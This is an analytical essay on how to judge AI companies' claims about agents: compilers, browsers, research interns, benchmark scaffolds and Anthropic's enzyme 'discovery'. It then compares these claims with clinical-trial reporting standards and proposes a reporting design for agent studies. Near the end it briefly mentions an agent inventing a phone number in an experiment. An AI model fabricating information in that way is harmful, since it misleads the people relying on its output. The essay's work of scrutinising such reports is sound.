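Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic started his $20,000 compiler project in early 2026 to find out how much a team of agents could build with little supervision. Sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel, without internet access, and wrote about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions. His main test of success was whether the compiler could build a working Linux kernel, and it did so for three types of processor.

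One of the first complaints on the project's public page was that the compiler could not compile "Hello, world", the tiny program with which most programming textbooks begin. The compiler couldn't find the standard header files, which nearly every C program needs, on the user's computer. The program compiled once users typed in the files' location by hand. Building the Linux kernel had never tested whether the compiler could find these files, because the kernel includes its own.

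Critics also objected that the compiler still depended on GCC, the established compiler. It relied on GCC's tools to turn its output into finished programs, and on GCC itself for a small piece of code that starts Linux on an ordinary PC. Carlini had disclosed both facts in his announcement, but people who saw only that agents had written a compiler "from scratch" that could build Linux could easily think it was ready to replace GCC.

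The criterion for Cursor's browser was vaguer. Wilson Lin wrote that his agents had produced over a million lines of code in a week. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote on X that they had produced more than three million lines and that the browser "kind of works". Several developers who downloaded the code could not build it. One blogger checked the last 100 saved versions and reported that none compiled cleanly. Within days Cursor published a version that compiled, with instructions. Simon Willison then ran it and found that it displayed real web pages legibly, though with obvious glitches.

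Truell had also said that the part of the browser that draws pages was written from scratch. Developers soon noticed that the agents had used components from Servo, an existing browser engine, to interpret the code of web pages. Reusing them was good engineering, since few programmers would write their own, but it made "from scratch" an overstatement. To know how much the agents had built, readers needed a list of the reused components.

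The broken versions were partly a deliberate choice. Lin later explained that when every change had to be free of errors, the agents spent too much time waiting for one another, so Cursor let them leave some errors for later. That policy is sensible for studying how to coordinate hundreds of agents, but it means the browser may not start for someone who downloads it on an arbitrary day.

Both companies' engineers were studying agents, and they chose a compiler and a browser because these are hard to build. They judged the projects by whether many agents could keep making progress on one large program without ruining each other's work. Users had only the finished program, so they judged it by whether it worked and whether they would want to maintain it. The two groups could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the projects had succeeded.

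Each group was wrong when it treated its own criterion as an answer to the other's question. A compiler that builds Linux may still not be ready for use, and its failure to compile "Hello, world" doesn't show that agents can't do difficult engineering. An engineer could fix the missing file location that caused the failure in minutes, whereas writing a compiler that can build Linux would take an expert months.

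A million lines of code is a poor criterion for both purposes. It measures how much the agents wrote, and a program that does the same work in half the lines is usually better. Cursor could have reported the browser's results on the Web Platform Tests, a public test suite that the major browser makers share. Readers would have learned more from a pass rate of even 20% than from the number of lines, because they could have compared it with the rates of other young browsers.

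### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that it might totally fail. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal.

OpenAI deserves credit for naming a date 11 months ahead, because missing it would have been embarrassing. But people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an "intern". The word might mean someone who completes well-specified tasks under supervision, or someone who saves their supervisor more time than they take up. Many human interns meet only the first definition, and companies hire them anyway, partly to find future employees. A company that uses an agent doesn't have that reason, so it will care mostly about the second definition.

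Even a precise success rate on research tasks doesn't settle whether an agent meets the second definition. Suppose it succeeds with probability p at tasks that would take a researcher T hours, and that checking its work takes c hours whether or not the work is right. On average the agent then saves

pT − c

hours per task. If the tasks take eight hours and checking takes two, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time saves 3.6 hours per task. One that succeeds 20% of the time wastes 0.4 hours per task, and the break-even point is 25%. With six hours of checking, the agent would need to succeed more than 75% of the time to be useful.

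The formula assumes that the researcher catches every failure. A wrong result that slips through could waste much more time than the agent saved, since other people may build on it. A company that reports how often its agent completes research tasks should therefore also report how long the tasks would take a person, how long checking takes and how many errors the checks miss. Announcements often include the time a person would need, but rarely the other two figures.

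An announcement may also say "automated" without specifying whether it means the individual tasks or the whole project. If an agent completes each task but a researcher still decides which task comes next, only the tasks are automated. Adding up success rates on separate tasks can't show how the agent would do on the whole project, because a project also includes decisions that nobody wrote down as tasks.

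### Better than what?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. It compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold from OpenAI and 62.7% with the standard one. Both scores are correct, but they measure the model in different setups.

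The 62.7% measures how well the model plays with the same scaffold that other models get, so it is the score to use for comparing models. The 99.9% measures how well the model can play with a scaffold its developer chose, which is closer to what customers would experience if they could use that scaffold too. It also shows that a system built on GPT-6 Astra can master these games, which someone who saw only the lower score might have doubted.

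Comparing the 99.9% with a competitor's score on the standard scaffold is misleading. If a rival model scored 70% with the standard scaffold, OpenAI could truthfully report 99.9% against 70%, even though the rival would be 7.3 points ahead when both used that scaffold. The rival might also score 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold, in which case nearly all of OpenAI's apparent lead would come from the scaffold.

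If nothing else differed between the two tests, the scaffold accounts for the 37.2-point difference. The higher score still can't be divided into 62.7 points from the model and the rest from the scaffold, because the scaffold would score nothing without a model, and a weaker model might gain much less from it.

A standard scaffold isn't always the fairer test of ability. If it discards notes that an agent would normally keep, for example, it measures how well the model plays without them. A developer's scaffold can overstate ability if it contains hints that help only with one kind of game. Testing that scaffold on unfamiliar games and other kinds of task would show how much of the gain is general, and testing it with other companies' models would show how much is specific to GPT-6 Astra.

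Comparisons with people are harder to interpret than comparisons with standard scaffolds because people differ so much. One target in Anthropic's protein design campaigns was RBX1, a protein that helps regulate other proteins. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a 40% hit rate on this target, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an earlier competition run by the testing laboratory Adaptyv. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds in its headline that Claude "beat human experts on some".

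The agent delivered 30 designs for RBX1, so a 40% hit rate means 12 bound. If the designs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true hit rate between about 25% and 58%. Luck therefore can't explain the gap between 40% and 3.7%, but the choice of competitors might. To use invented numbers, suppose 5% of the competition's designs came from experts with a hit rate of 40%, and the rest came from beginners with a hit rate of 1.8%. The average would be 3.7%, and Claude would have matched the experts. Readers can therefore learn little about experts from an average over all entrants.

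The competition took place earlier, when the entrants may have had worse software. RBX1 is also a favorable target to pick, since Claude's hit rate over all 15 targets was only 26.8%.

In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic says it mostly chose targets that researchers often use in benchmarks, so that it could compare its hit rates with published ones. This costs much less than hiring a team of experts for comparison, but scientists have published a lot about such targets, and the model may have learned from that work. Anthropic partly addressed this by adding two newer targets. It also expects expert protein designers to get even better results by guiding Claude, so a drug company may learn most by comparing its own experts' results with and without the agent.

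To support the claim that Claude beats experts, Anthropic could give several experts the same targets, software and amount of computing, let each submit 30 designs, and have the laboratory test all the designs without knowing who made them. Until someone does this, the 40% is good evidence that the agent can design binders for RBX1, but weak evidence about how it compares with the best humans.

### New to whom?

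On October 17, 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and had made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The database lists a problem as open when Bloom personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers, all written by mathematicians. Weil deleted his post.

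A few days earlier, Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had described one of these finds accurately. He wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years before. Weil's version left out the existing solutions, so it falsely presented search results as new mathematics.

The searches were still useful. Old papers often use different terms for the same idea, and a solution may appear as a side remark in a paper about something else. A mathematician who misses it can waste months. OpenAI's collection of case studies, published a month later, correctly presented the ten finds as results of literature searches.

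Showing that ten solutions were old did not establish whether the model could find new ones, so readers who took the episode as proof that AI could not solve open Erdős problems were also mistaken. DeepMind's agent produced a few apparently new solutions that December.

"New" can mean at least four things:

- New to the agent. It worked out the result and did not look it up or remember it from its training.
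- New to a list. A database like Bloom's has no record of the result.
- New to the literature. Nobody has published it.
- New to the field. No specialist knows it, even from unpublished work.

Weil's post was true only in the second sense. Four of the solutions in DeepMind's project were apparently new to the agent, though humans had already published them. Scientists usually use the third sense to award credit, because publication is easy to date and gives others access to the result. The fourth is the hardest to establish, since specialists have no duty to reveal what they haven't published.

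No search can prove that a result is new to the literature, because a single earlier paper that the search missed would refute the claim. A careful company therefore says that it knows of no earlier publication and describes where it searched.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic made its most disputed claim of novelty on September 23, 2026, when it introduced its own biology laboratory and the laboratory's first result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The comparison to CRISPR attracted a lot of attention because scientists had turned that bacterial immune system into a tool for editing genes.

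The system occurs in jumbo phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes. It has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene next to it, and a stretch of DNA in which similar units, each about 200 DNA letters long, repeat at regular intervals. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call such systems array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

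Biologists search large DNA databases with programs that look for features someone has specified in advance, so the programs miss anything odd that nobody thought of. An expert reading the DNA might notice it, but there is far too much for experts to read. Yoon and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, hoped that agents could do some of this reading.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents received one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database. They then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks.

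| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Clusters of reverse transcriptases that the agents recovered | about 200,000 |
| Families of possible partners that they scored | 3,564 |
| Reports that they wrote for human reviewers | 19 |
| Systems that Anthropic announced | 1 |

Press reports give slightly different figures, but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), for example, gives 3,500 candidates and 20 reports.

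The 19 reports are a better denominator for the success rate than the 200,000 clusters, most of which were material to search through that the agents never proposed as discoveries. If most of the other 18 reports also described new systems, the agents did much better than one in 19, but if most were worthless, a human had to recognize the good one. Yoon and colleagues place ART "among the top candidates", which suggests that some of the others were also promising.

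The agents found ART outside their main line of search. One of them was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. This matters for the claim of autonomy because the brief had asked for reverse transcriptase systems in general, and nobody had told the agent to look at this stretch of DNA.

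Humans did more after that. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares three descriptions from the company:

- In its post, Anthropic wrote that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work".
- In the preprint, the scientists wrote that in the second phase they "directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

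The first description is fair for the 21.5-hour search but leaves out the direction humans gave afterward. Human scientists also did all the laboratory work, which showed that the phage copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the phage probably uses them for something.

Nobody knows what ART does. Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the RNAs. The comparison with CRISPR rests on how the parts are arranged. Anthropic pointed out that only a handful of known systems share these features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART, but it doesn't show that ART can do any of those things.

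Some coverage went further than the evidence. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026) quotes a news report that described "enzymes that work in a new way". This was wrong, because the scientists had not shown that the enzyme works at all. Reuters used a more cautious headline, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*.

### The biologist who already knew

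Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had first come across them in jumbo phages in 2022. His team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

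Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". That is compatible with everything Mestre said. The company had also acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and Amodei had mentioned a partly similar system discovered by a Stanford team. On the available evidence, no one had published a description of ART as a whole, but researchers in the field already knew of it.

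Mestre's second, more serious concern was that Anthropic might have trained later models on his team's conversations with Claude. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it unpublished information. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, reports that Mestre decided to stop using Claude and advised others to look for alternatives. Anthropic denied the suspicion, saying that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

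If Anthropic is right, Mestre's earlier work affects only who deserves credit. But if the agent learned about the repeats from a biologist, as Mestre suspects, it did not discover them autonomously, and the company's main claim fails too. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that settles the question.

The search records favor Anthropic's account. An agent that remembered ART from its training might have gone straight to jumbo phages, while this one came across the repeats during another task and investigated them step by step. Yoon and colleagues also traced its behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests an ability to notice repeats in general. But even with that ability, something the model had learned could have made it more likely to look in the right place. Anthropic also controls the records and the training data.

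Critics used Shipman's remark against the company, but it makes Mestre's suspicion less likely to be correct. If many specialists had noticed these systems independently, the repeats must be fairly easy to notice for anyone who looks at the right DNA, and a search through 200,000 clusters of the relevant enzymes would probably find them without any leak. The coincidence would be more suspicious if only Mestre's team had known.

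Anthropic could provide stronger evidence than a denial. It could let an outside expert search the training data for the terms that Mestre's team used, including "jumbotron". It could also ask the same model, without access to any DNA, what lies next to these enzymes in jumbo phages. If the model described the repeats correctly, it would have learned about them somewhere, though perhaps from a public talk or poster. If it couldn't, a leak would be less likely but still possible, since models can't always recall what they have learned.

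### Whether noticing a pattern is a discovery

Other biologists accepted that the agents had noticed the repeats but objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by one biologist. He or she argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review concluded that the agents had done useful grunt work but had not made a discovery.

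Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive. After reading the preprint, he called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it "merits further investigation". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considered it a major advance, even though nobody knows what the system is for, because the AI had done most of the work on its own. She was judging what the agents could do without help, while the critics were judging how much biologists had learned about phages.

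MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes how Zhang's own laboratory found a group of proteins whose genes sit beside regularly spaced repeats, also mostly in phages and also reminiscent of CRISPR. The team used an AI model to sort the proteins, so the project began much as Anthropic's did. But by the time of the announcement, the team knew that the repeats produce RNA guides, that the proteins bind these guides, and that some of the proteins have a DNA-cutting part next to the binding site. Anthropic announced ART at a much earlier stage.

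The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for, and no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Biologists now regard the 1987 paper as the start of CRISPR research, so noticing repeats can turn out to be important. But nobody could have known that at the time, and most strange patterns in DNA never lead to a technology.

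The critics' claim that noticing is easy also depends on what the agents are compared with. Noticing may be easy for an expert who is already looking at the right stretch of DNA, but a biologist who spent ten minutes on each of the 3,564 candidate families would need about 15 weeks. A biologist would use software too, though, and programs that find repeated DNA have existed for decades. Someone could run one on the DNA around the same 200,000 clusters and count the interesting patterns it finds and the false leads a person would have to discard. The agents' advantage would be small if the program easily found ART, but if it listed ART among thousands of uninteresting repeats, the agents would have done something that ordinary software can't.

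Yoon and colleagues conclude their abstract by saying that AI models can detect anomalies and drive analyses "to initiate biological discoveries". Most of the critics could probably accept this, since it covers only the start of a discovery. The preprint's title and the headline of Anthropic's post, which far more people read than the abstract, both claim a completed discovery.

Experiments could settle much of the remaining disagreement about ART itself. Biologists could test whether the enzyme copies the short RNAs into DNA, and whether a phage without the repeats infects bacteria less well. If ART does nothing like cutting, copying or pasting DNA, the agents will still have noticed a real pattern that nobody had published, but the comparison with CRISPR will have been premature.

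## What clinical trials must report, and how announcements compare

Like AI companies, drug companies test their own products, choose how to measure success and profit from good results. Medical researchers have had decades to learn how this distorts the evidence, and they have written detailed rules for what a trial report must contain. The best known are CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which an international group of researchers and journal editors first published in 1996.

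*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has a checklist of 30 items and a diagram that accounts for every participant. This version adds seven items, revises three and deletes one. A new section on open science covers who paid for the trial and where readers can find its registration, plan and data. Other additions cover how the researchers looked for harms, whom they included in each analysis and how they actually delivered the treatment.

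CONSORT applies to randomized trials, which assign participants by chance to a treatment or an alternative, such as a placebo. It covers only reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item on the checklist, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade a trial's quality. But a complete report at least lets readers see what was wrong with the trial.

### Six safeguards

Researchers register a trial by entering its plan in a public database, ideally before they enroll the first patient. If they never publish the results, outsiders can still see that the trial existed. CONSORT requires the date of registration, so readers can check whether the trial was registered before enrollment began.

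The plan names a primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment. The report has to specify this outcome precisely, for example as "the average change in systolic blood pressure after 12 weeks" rather than just "blood pressure", because researchers who leave the details open can try several versions and report the best one. Researchers may change the outcome later if they say so and explain why.

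The flow diagram shows how many people the researchers assigned to each group, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many entered the final analysis.

Analysis by assignment, or intention to treat, keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Suppose a drug makes half of its users so ill that they quit, while most of the others recover. An analysis of only those who finished would make the drug look excellent. CONSORT doesn't require analysis by assignment, but it does require researchers to define who is in each analysis. Anthropic similarly defined what was in its analysis when it excluded a protein target that had spoiled the measurements. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a review of antidepressant trials. The published analyses mostly left out patients who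 had dropped out, while the analyses companies had to file with the regulator included them.

Blinded assessment means that the people who judge the results don't know which patients got the treatment. It matters most when they must use judgment, for example to rate how depressed somebody is. Hengartner (2017), in *Methodological Flaws, Conflicts of Interest, and Scientific Fallacies*, argues that part of the measured benefit of antidepressants may come from assessors who could tell who was taking the drug.

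Finally, the report must list all harms and unintended events in each group and explain how the researchers looked for them. Vague labels can hide serious harms. According to *Why we need easy access*, some companies recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts under headings such as "emotional lability".

### Antidepressants, as filed and as published

Drug companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and report the results by the methods they specified beforehand. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants to find what medical journals had left out.

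| | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Article presented it as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Article presented it as not positive | 0 | 3 |
| No article about the trial | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. Most of the gap came from publication bias, the tendency for good results to be published more often than bad ones. The rest came from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. In all 11 trials, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the primary outcome, and the article highlighted a different result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the primary outcome.

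Some of the 23 trials in the bottom row had been published in articles that covered several trials at once, which Turner and colleagues did not count. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later study of the same 74 trials, found that only nine were completely unpublished. Another 23 of the 74 had appeared only in pooled articles, which gave the individual result on the original question for only 22% of those 23 trials. A company can therefore publish most of its trials and still make its failures hard to find.

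The selection inflated the drugs' apparent benefit by about a third, from 0.31 to 0.41 standard deviations. But each of the 12 drugs still did better than placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. Someone who heard that half the trials had failed and concluded that the drugs did nothing would have underestimated the measured benefit by 0.31, while someone who trusted the journals would have overestimated it by 0.10.

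Readers of AI announcements are in the same position as the doctor. They see what companies publish and have no equivalent of the FDA's files to compare it with.

### What registration changed

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

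In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been able to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the 25 trials might have looked like successes.

This is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Many had probably enrolled patients before anyone could register them, though registration could still have committed the researchers to an outcome measure before they knew the results.

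Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2008 paper by looking at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 of those accurately. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

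The paper lists 30 trials and gives a public registry number for 22 of them. All 22 were published in a journal in some form, but six of the eight without a number were not. That fits the idea that a trial is harder to leave unpublished once the public knows about it. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so the pattern may reflect how that drug's developers behaved.

### Endorsing a rule and following it

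Hundreds of medical journals endorse CONSORT. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether endorsing journals follow it by checking every trial that five leading ones published during six weeks in 2015. In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones and the article didn't disclose it, which researchers call outcome switching. The articles added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. *COMPare* counted openly declared changes as correct.

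The 87% figure overstates how often readers were misled about a trial's main finding. The average trial had planned about 14 outcomes, most of them secondary, and a trial counted toward the 87% if it had even one undisclosed change. More worrying, 13 trials (19%) failed to report at least one planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any of the changes affected patients.

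They sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received.

Endorsement may still do some good. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. None of the evaluations was an experiment, so the differences may exist only because careful journals are more likely to endorse CONSORT. Three of the five reviewers led the development of CONSORT.

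An AI company's promise to follow a reporting standard would likewise be a mildly good sign, but it would matter less than whether somebody compares the company's reports with its plans.

### Press releases

A company's blog post is more like a university press release than a journal article. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they announced and with 668 news stories. Claims that went beyond the paper were counted as exaggerated.

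| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

So journalists did not introduce most of the exaggeration. This doesn't prove that the press releases caused it, since some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The results held up for causal claims and animal research but not for advice, which is hard to classify. For example, a press officer who adds a sensible warning not to eat too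 much chocolate would count as exaggerating.

Exaggeration apparently gained the universities little extra news coverage. In the original study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50% of the others. That difference is compatible with anything from nine points less coverage to 22 points more, and a Dutch study did find that exaggerated releases got more coverage. Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage. Releases that added a caveat to a causal claim got coverage 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one, though few releases included caveats.

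Exaggeration about animal research also fell between the two studies, from 36% of releases to 21%. In the meantime, most of the universities had promised to mention animal research in relevant press releases, and Bratton and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the drop. A narrow promise that anyone can check may work better than a general promise to be accurate.

An AI company's post is often harder to check than a university's press release because there may be no paper behind it, or only one by the company's own staff. When there is a longer report, readers can compare the two, as Sumner and colleagues did. For example, a reader who compares Anthropic's short announcement about the espionage campaign with the longer report can see that the announcement left out the word "tactical".

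### Trials of medical AI

Researchers have already adapted these rules to one kind of AI. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, presented CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for trials of medical AI systems. Several of them would be just as useful in an announcement about an agent:

- Which version of the system the researchers used, and whether it changed during the trial.
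- Whether people helped to select or prepare the system's inputs, and what expertise they needed. A doctor who picks the video clips in which an AI looks for polyps is doing part of the work.
- How the system's output affected the decisions that people made.
- What errors the system made and how the researchers found them. If they did not analyze errors, they must justify that.
- Whether and how others can get access to the system.

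DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when clinicians first try out an AI system that advises them on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on usefulness, safety, human factors (how people work with the system) and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* reproduces its checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe the intended users and where the system fits into a patient's care. The checklist also suggests including the main safety results and the evaluation of human factors in the study's summary. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording how clinicians review, override or act on the AI's advice. The equivalent for an agent is a list of human interventions with the reason for each.

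Compliance is poor so far. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of trials in which patients, clinicians or other people used generative AI, nearly always a language model. Only 23% fully reported the AI's version, 34% the interaction between people and the AI, and 37% the errors. The scoring was strict. For instance, to get credit for the version, a report also had to state whether the version changed during the trial, so more than 23% may have named the model.

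Ko and colleagues also found that CONSORT-AI doesn't fit language models well. It doesn't cover the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the settings or how people accessed the model, although all of these can change the model's answers.

### A 200-task study of an agent

The six safeguards translate fairly directly into rules for testing agents.

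| In a clinical trial | In a study of an agent |
|---|---|
| Registration before enrollment | The company publishes the task list, the versions of model and scaffold, the budget and the analysis before the first run |
| Primary outcome | One exact measure, such as the share of bugs for which a reviewer accepts the agent's first fix |
| Flow diagram | Every task appears, including those that ended in a crash, a timeout or a human rescue |
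| Analysis by assignment | Every task the agent received counts, whether or not it finished |
| Blinded assessment | Reviewers don't know whether the fix came from this agent, another agent or a person |
| Reporting of harms | The report lists deleted files, leaked data, invented information and other unintended events |

If a company registers a task in public, an agent with internet access might find the answers. The company can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. But a company could register ten plans this way and later reveal only the one that went well, so outsiders also need to see how many it registered.

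Suppose a company registers a study of an agent that fixes bugs. The agent gets one attempt at each bug, with a limit of four hours. The primary outcome is the share of bugs for which the agent, without human help, produces a fix that reviewers accept. The flow diagram could look like this:

- The company considered 260 bugs.
  - It excluded 60 before the first run: 35 duplicates, 15 that needed special hardware and ten that involved customers' private data.
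- It assigned 200 bugs to the agent.
  - Eight runs never started because the test environment was broken.
- The agent started work on 192 bugs.
  - The scaffold crashed on 12.
  - The agent ran out of time on 20.
- The agent submitted fixes for 160 bugs.
  - A human had rescued 24 of these runs. Reviewers accepted 20 of the fixes.
  - The agent had worked alone on the other 136. Reviewers accepted 104 of the fixes.

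A company that wanted an impressive headline could truthfully write that reviewers accepted 78% of the agent's fixes (124 of 160). The primary outcome is 104 of 200, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 59%.

The diagram lets readers who disagree with the company's choices calculate their own rate. Someone who thinks the eight broken environments aren't evidence about the agent can leave them out and get 54%. The rescues matter more, because some of the 20 accepted fixes that involved human help might have succeeded without it. If the help never did any harm, the agent alone would have fixed between 52% and 62% of the bugs. Crashes should normally count as failures, as they would for a customer. A company may rerun tasks after an outside server fails, but it should set the rule for doing so beforehand and apply it without looking at how the run was going.

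The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the company gives an older agent the same 200 bugs. It finishes 120, all without help, and reviewers accept 96 of its fixes. The older agent has a higher acceptance rate for fixes submitted without help, 80% against 76%, but the newer agent's accepted fixes cover more of the 200 bugs, 52% against 48%. The newer agent's four-point lead across all 200 bugs could easily be luck, but the older agent's apparent lead comes from giving up on bugs that the newer one tries to fix.

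The diagram has no place for harms, so the company needs to list them separately. That list would include the phone number the agent invented in Kapoor and colleagues' App Store experiment.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

These rules suit claims about how often an agent succeeds or whether it does better than an alternative, because such claims depend on unreported attempts. The rules mostly don't matter for claims that an agent did something at least once, since a reader can judge those without knowing the number of attempts. For example, a reader has no reason to reject a machine-checked proof because it lacks a flow diagram.

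A drug stays the same throughout a two-year trial, but a company may update its agent every week. Liu and colleagues discussed systems that keep learning during use but left them out of CONSORT-AI because medicine had no real examples yet. A company can freeze one version of its agent for a test that lasts a few days, but the result applies only to that version. The company could rerun 50 of the 200 tasks after each update as a rough check. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the check would catch a large decline but miss a small one. Developers might also start tuning the agent to those 50 tasks.

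In other ways, agents are much easier to study than patients. Trials have to assign treatments at random because a patient can't go back and try the other drug in the same condition. Researchers can reset a bug and give it to a second agent, so they can compare the two on identical tasks. They can also repeat every attempt and keep a complete log. They need random assignment again when people are part of the experiment, because a programmer who has already fixed a bug can't fix it afresh with an agent's help.

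Blinding can be harder than in a drug trial, where the placebo looks like the real pill, because reviewers may recognize an agent's work by its style. Tests and proof checkers avoid this problem, but they check less.

### The cost of the rules

Many people at AI companies would object that this is too slow and expensive for product news. Drug trials have strict rules because mistakes can kill patients, while an exaggerated post about bug fixes mostly wastes some customers' time. By the time a company had registered a study, found blinded reviewers and written up 30 items, it would have released a better agent, and few people would care about the old one.

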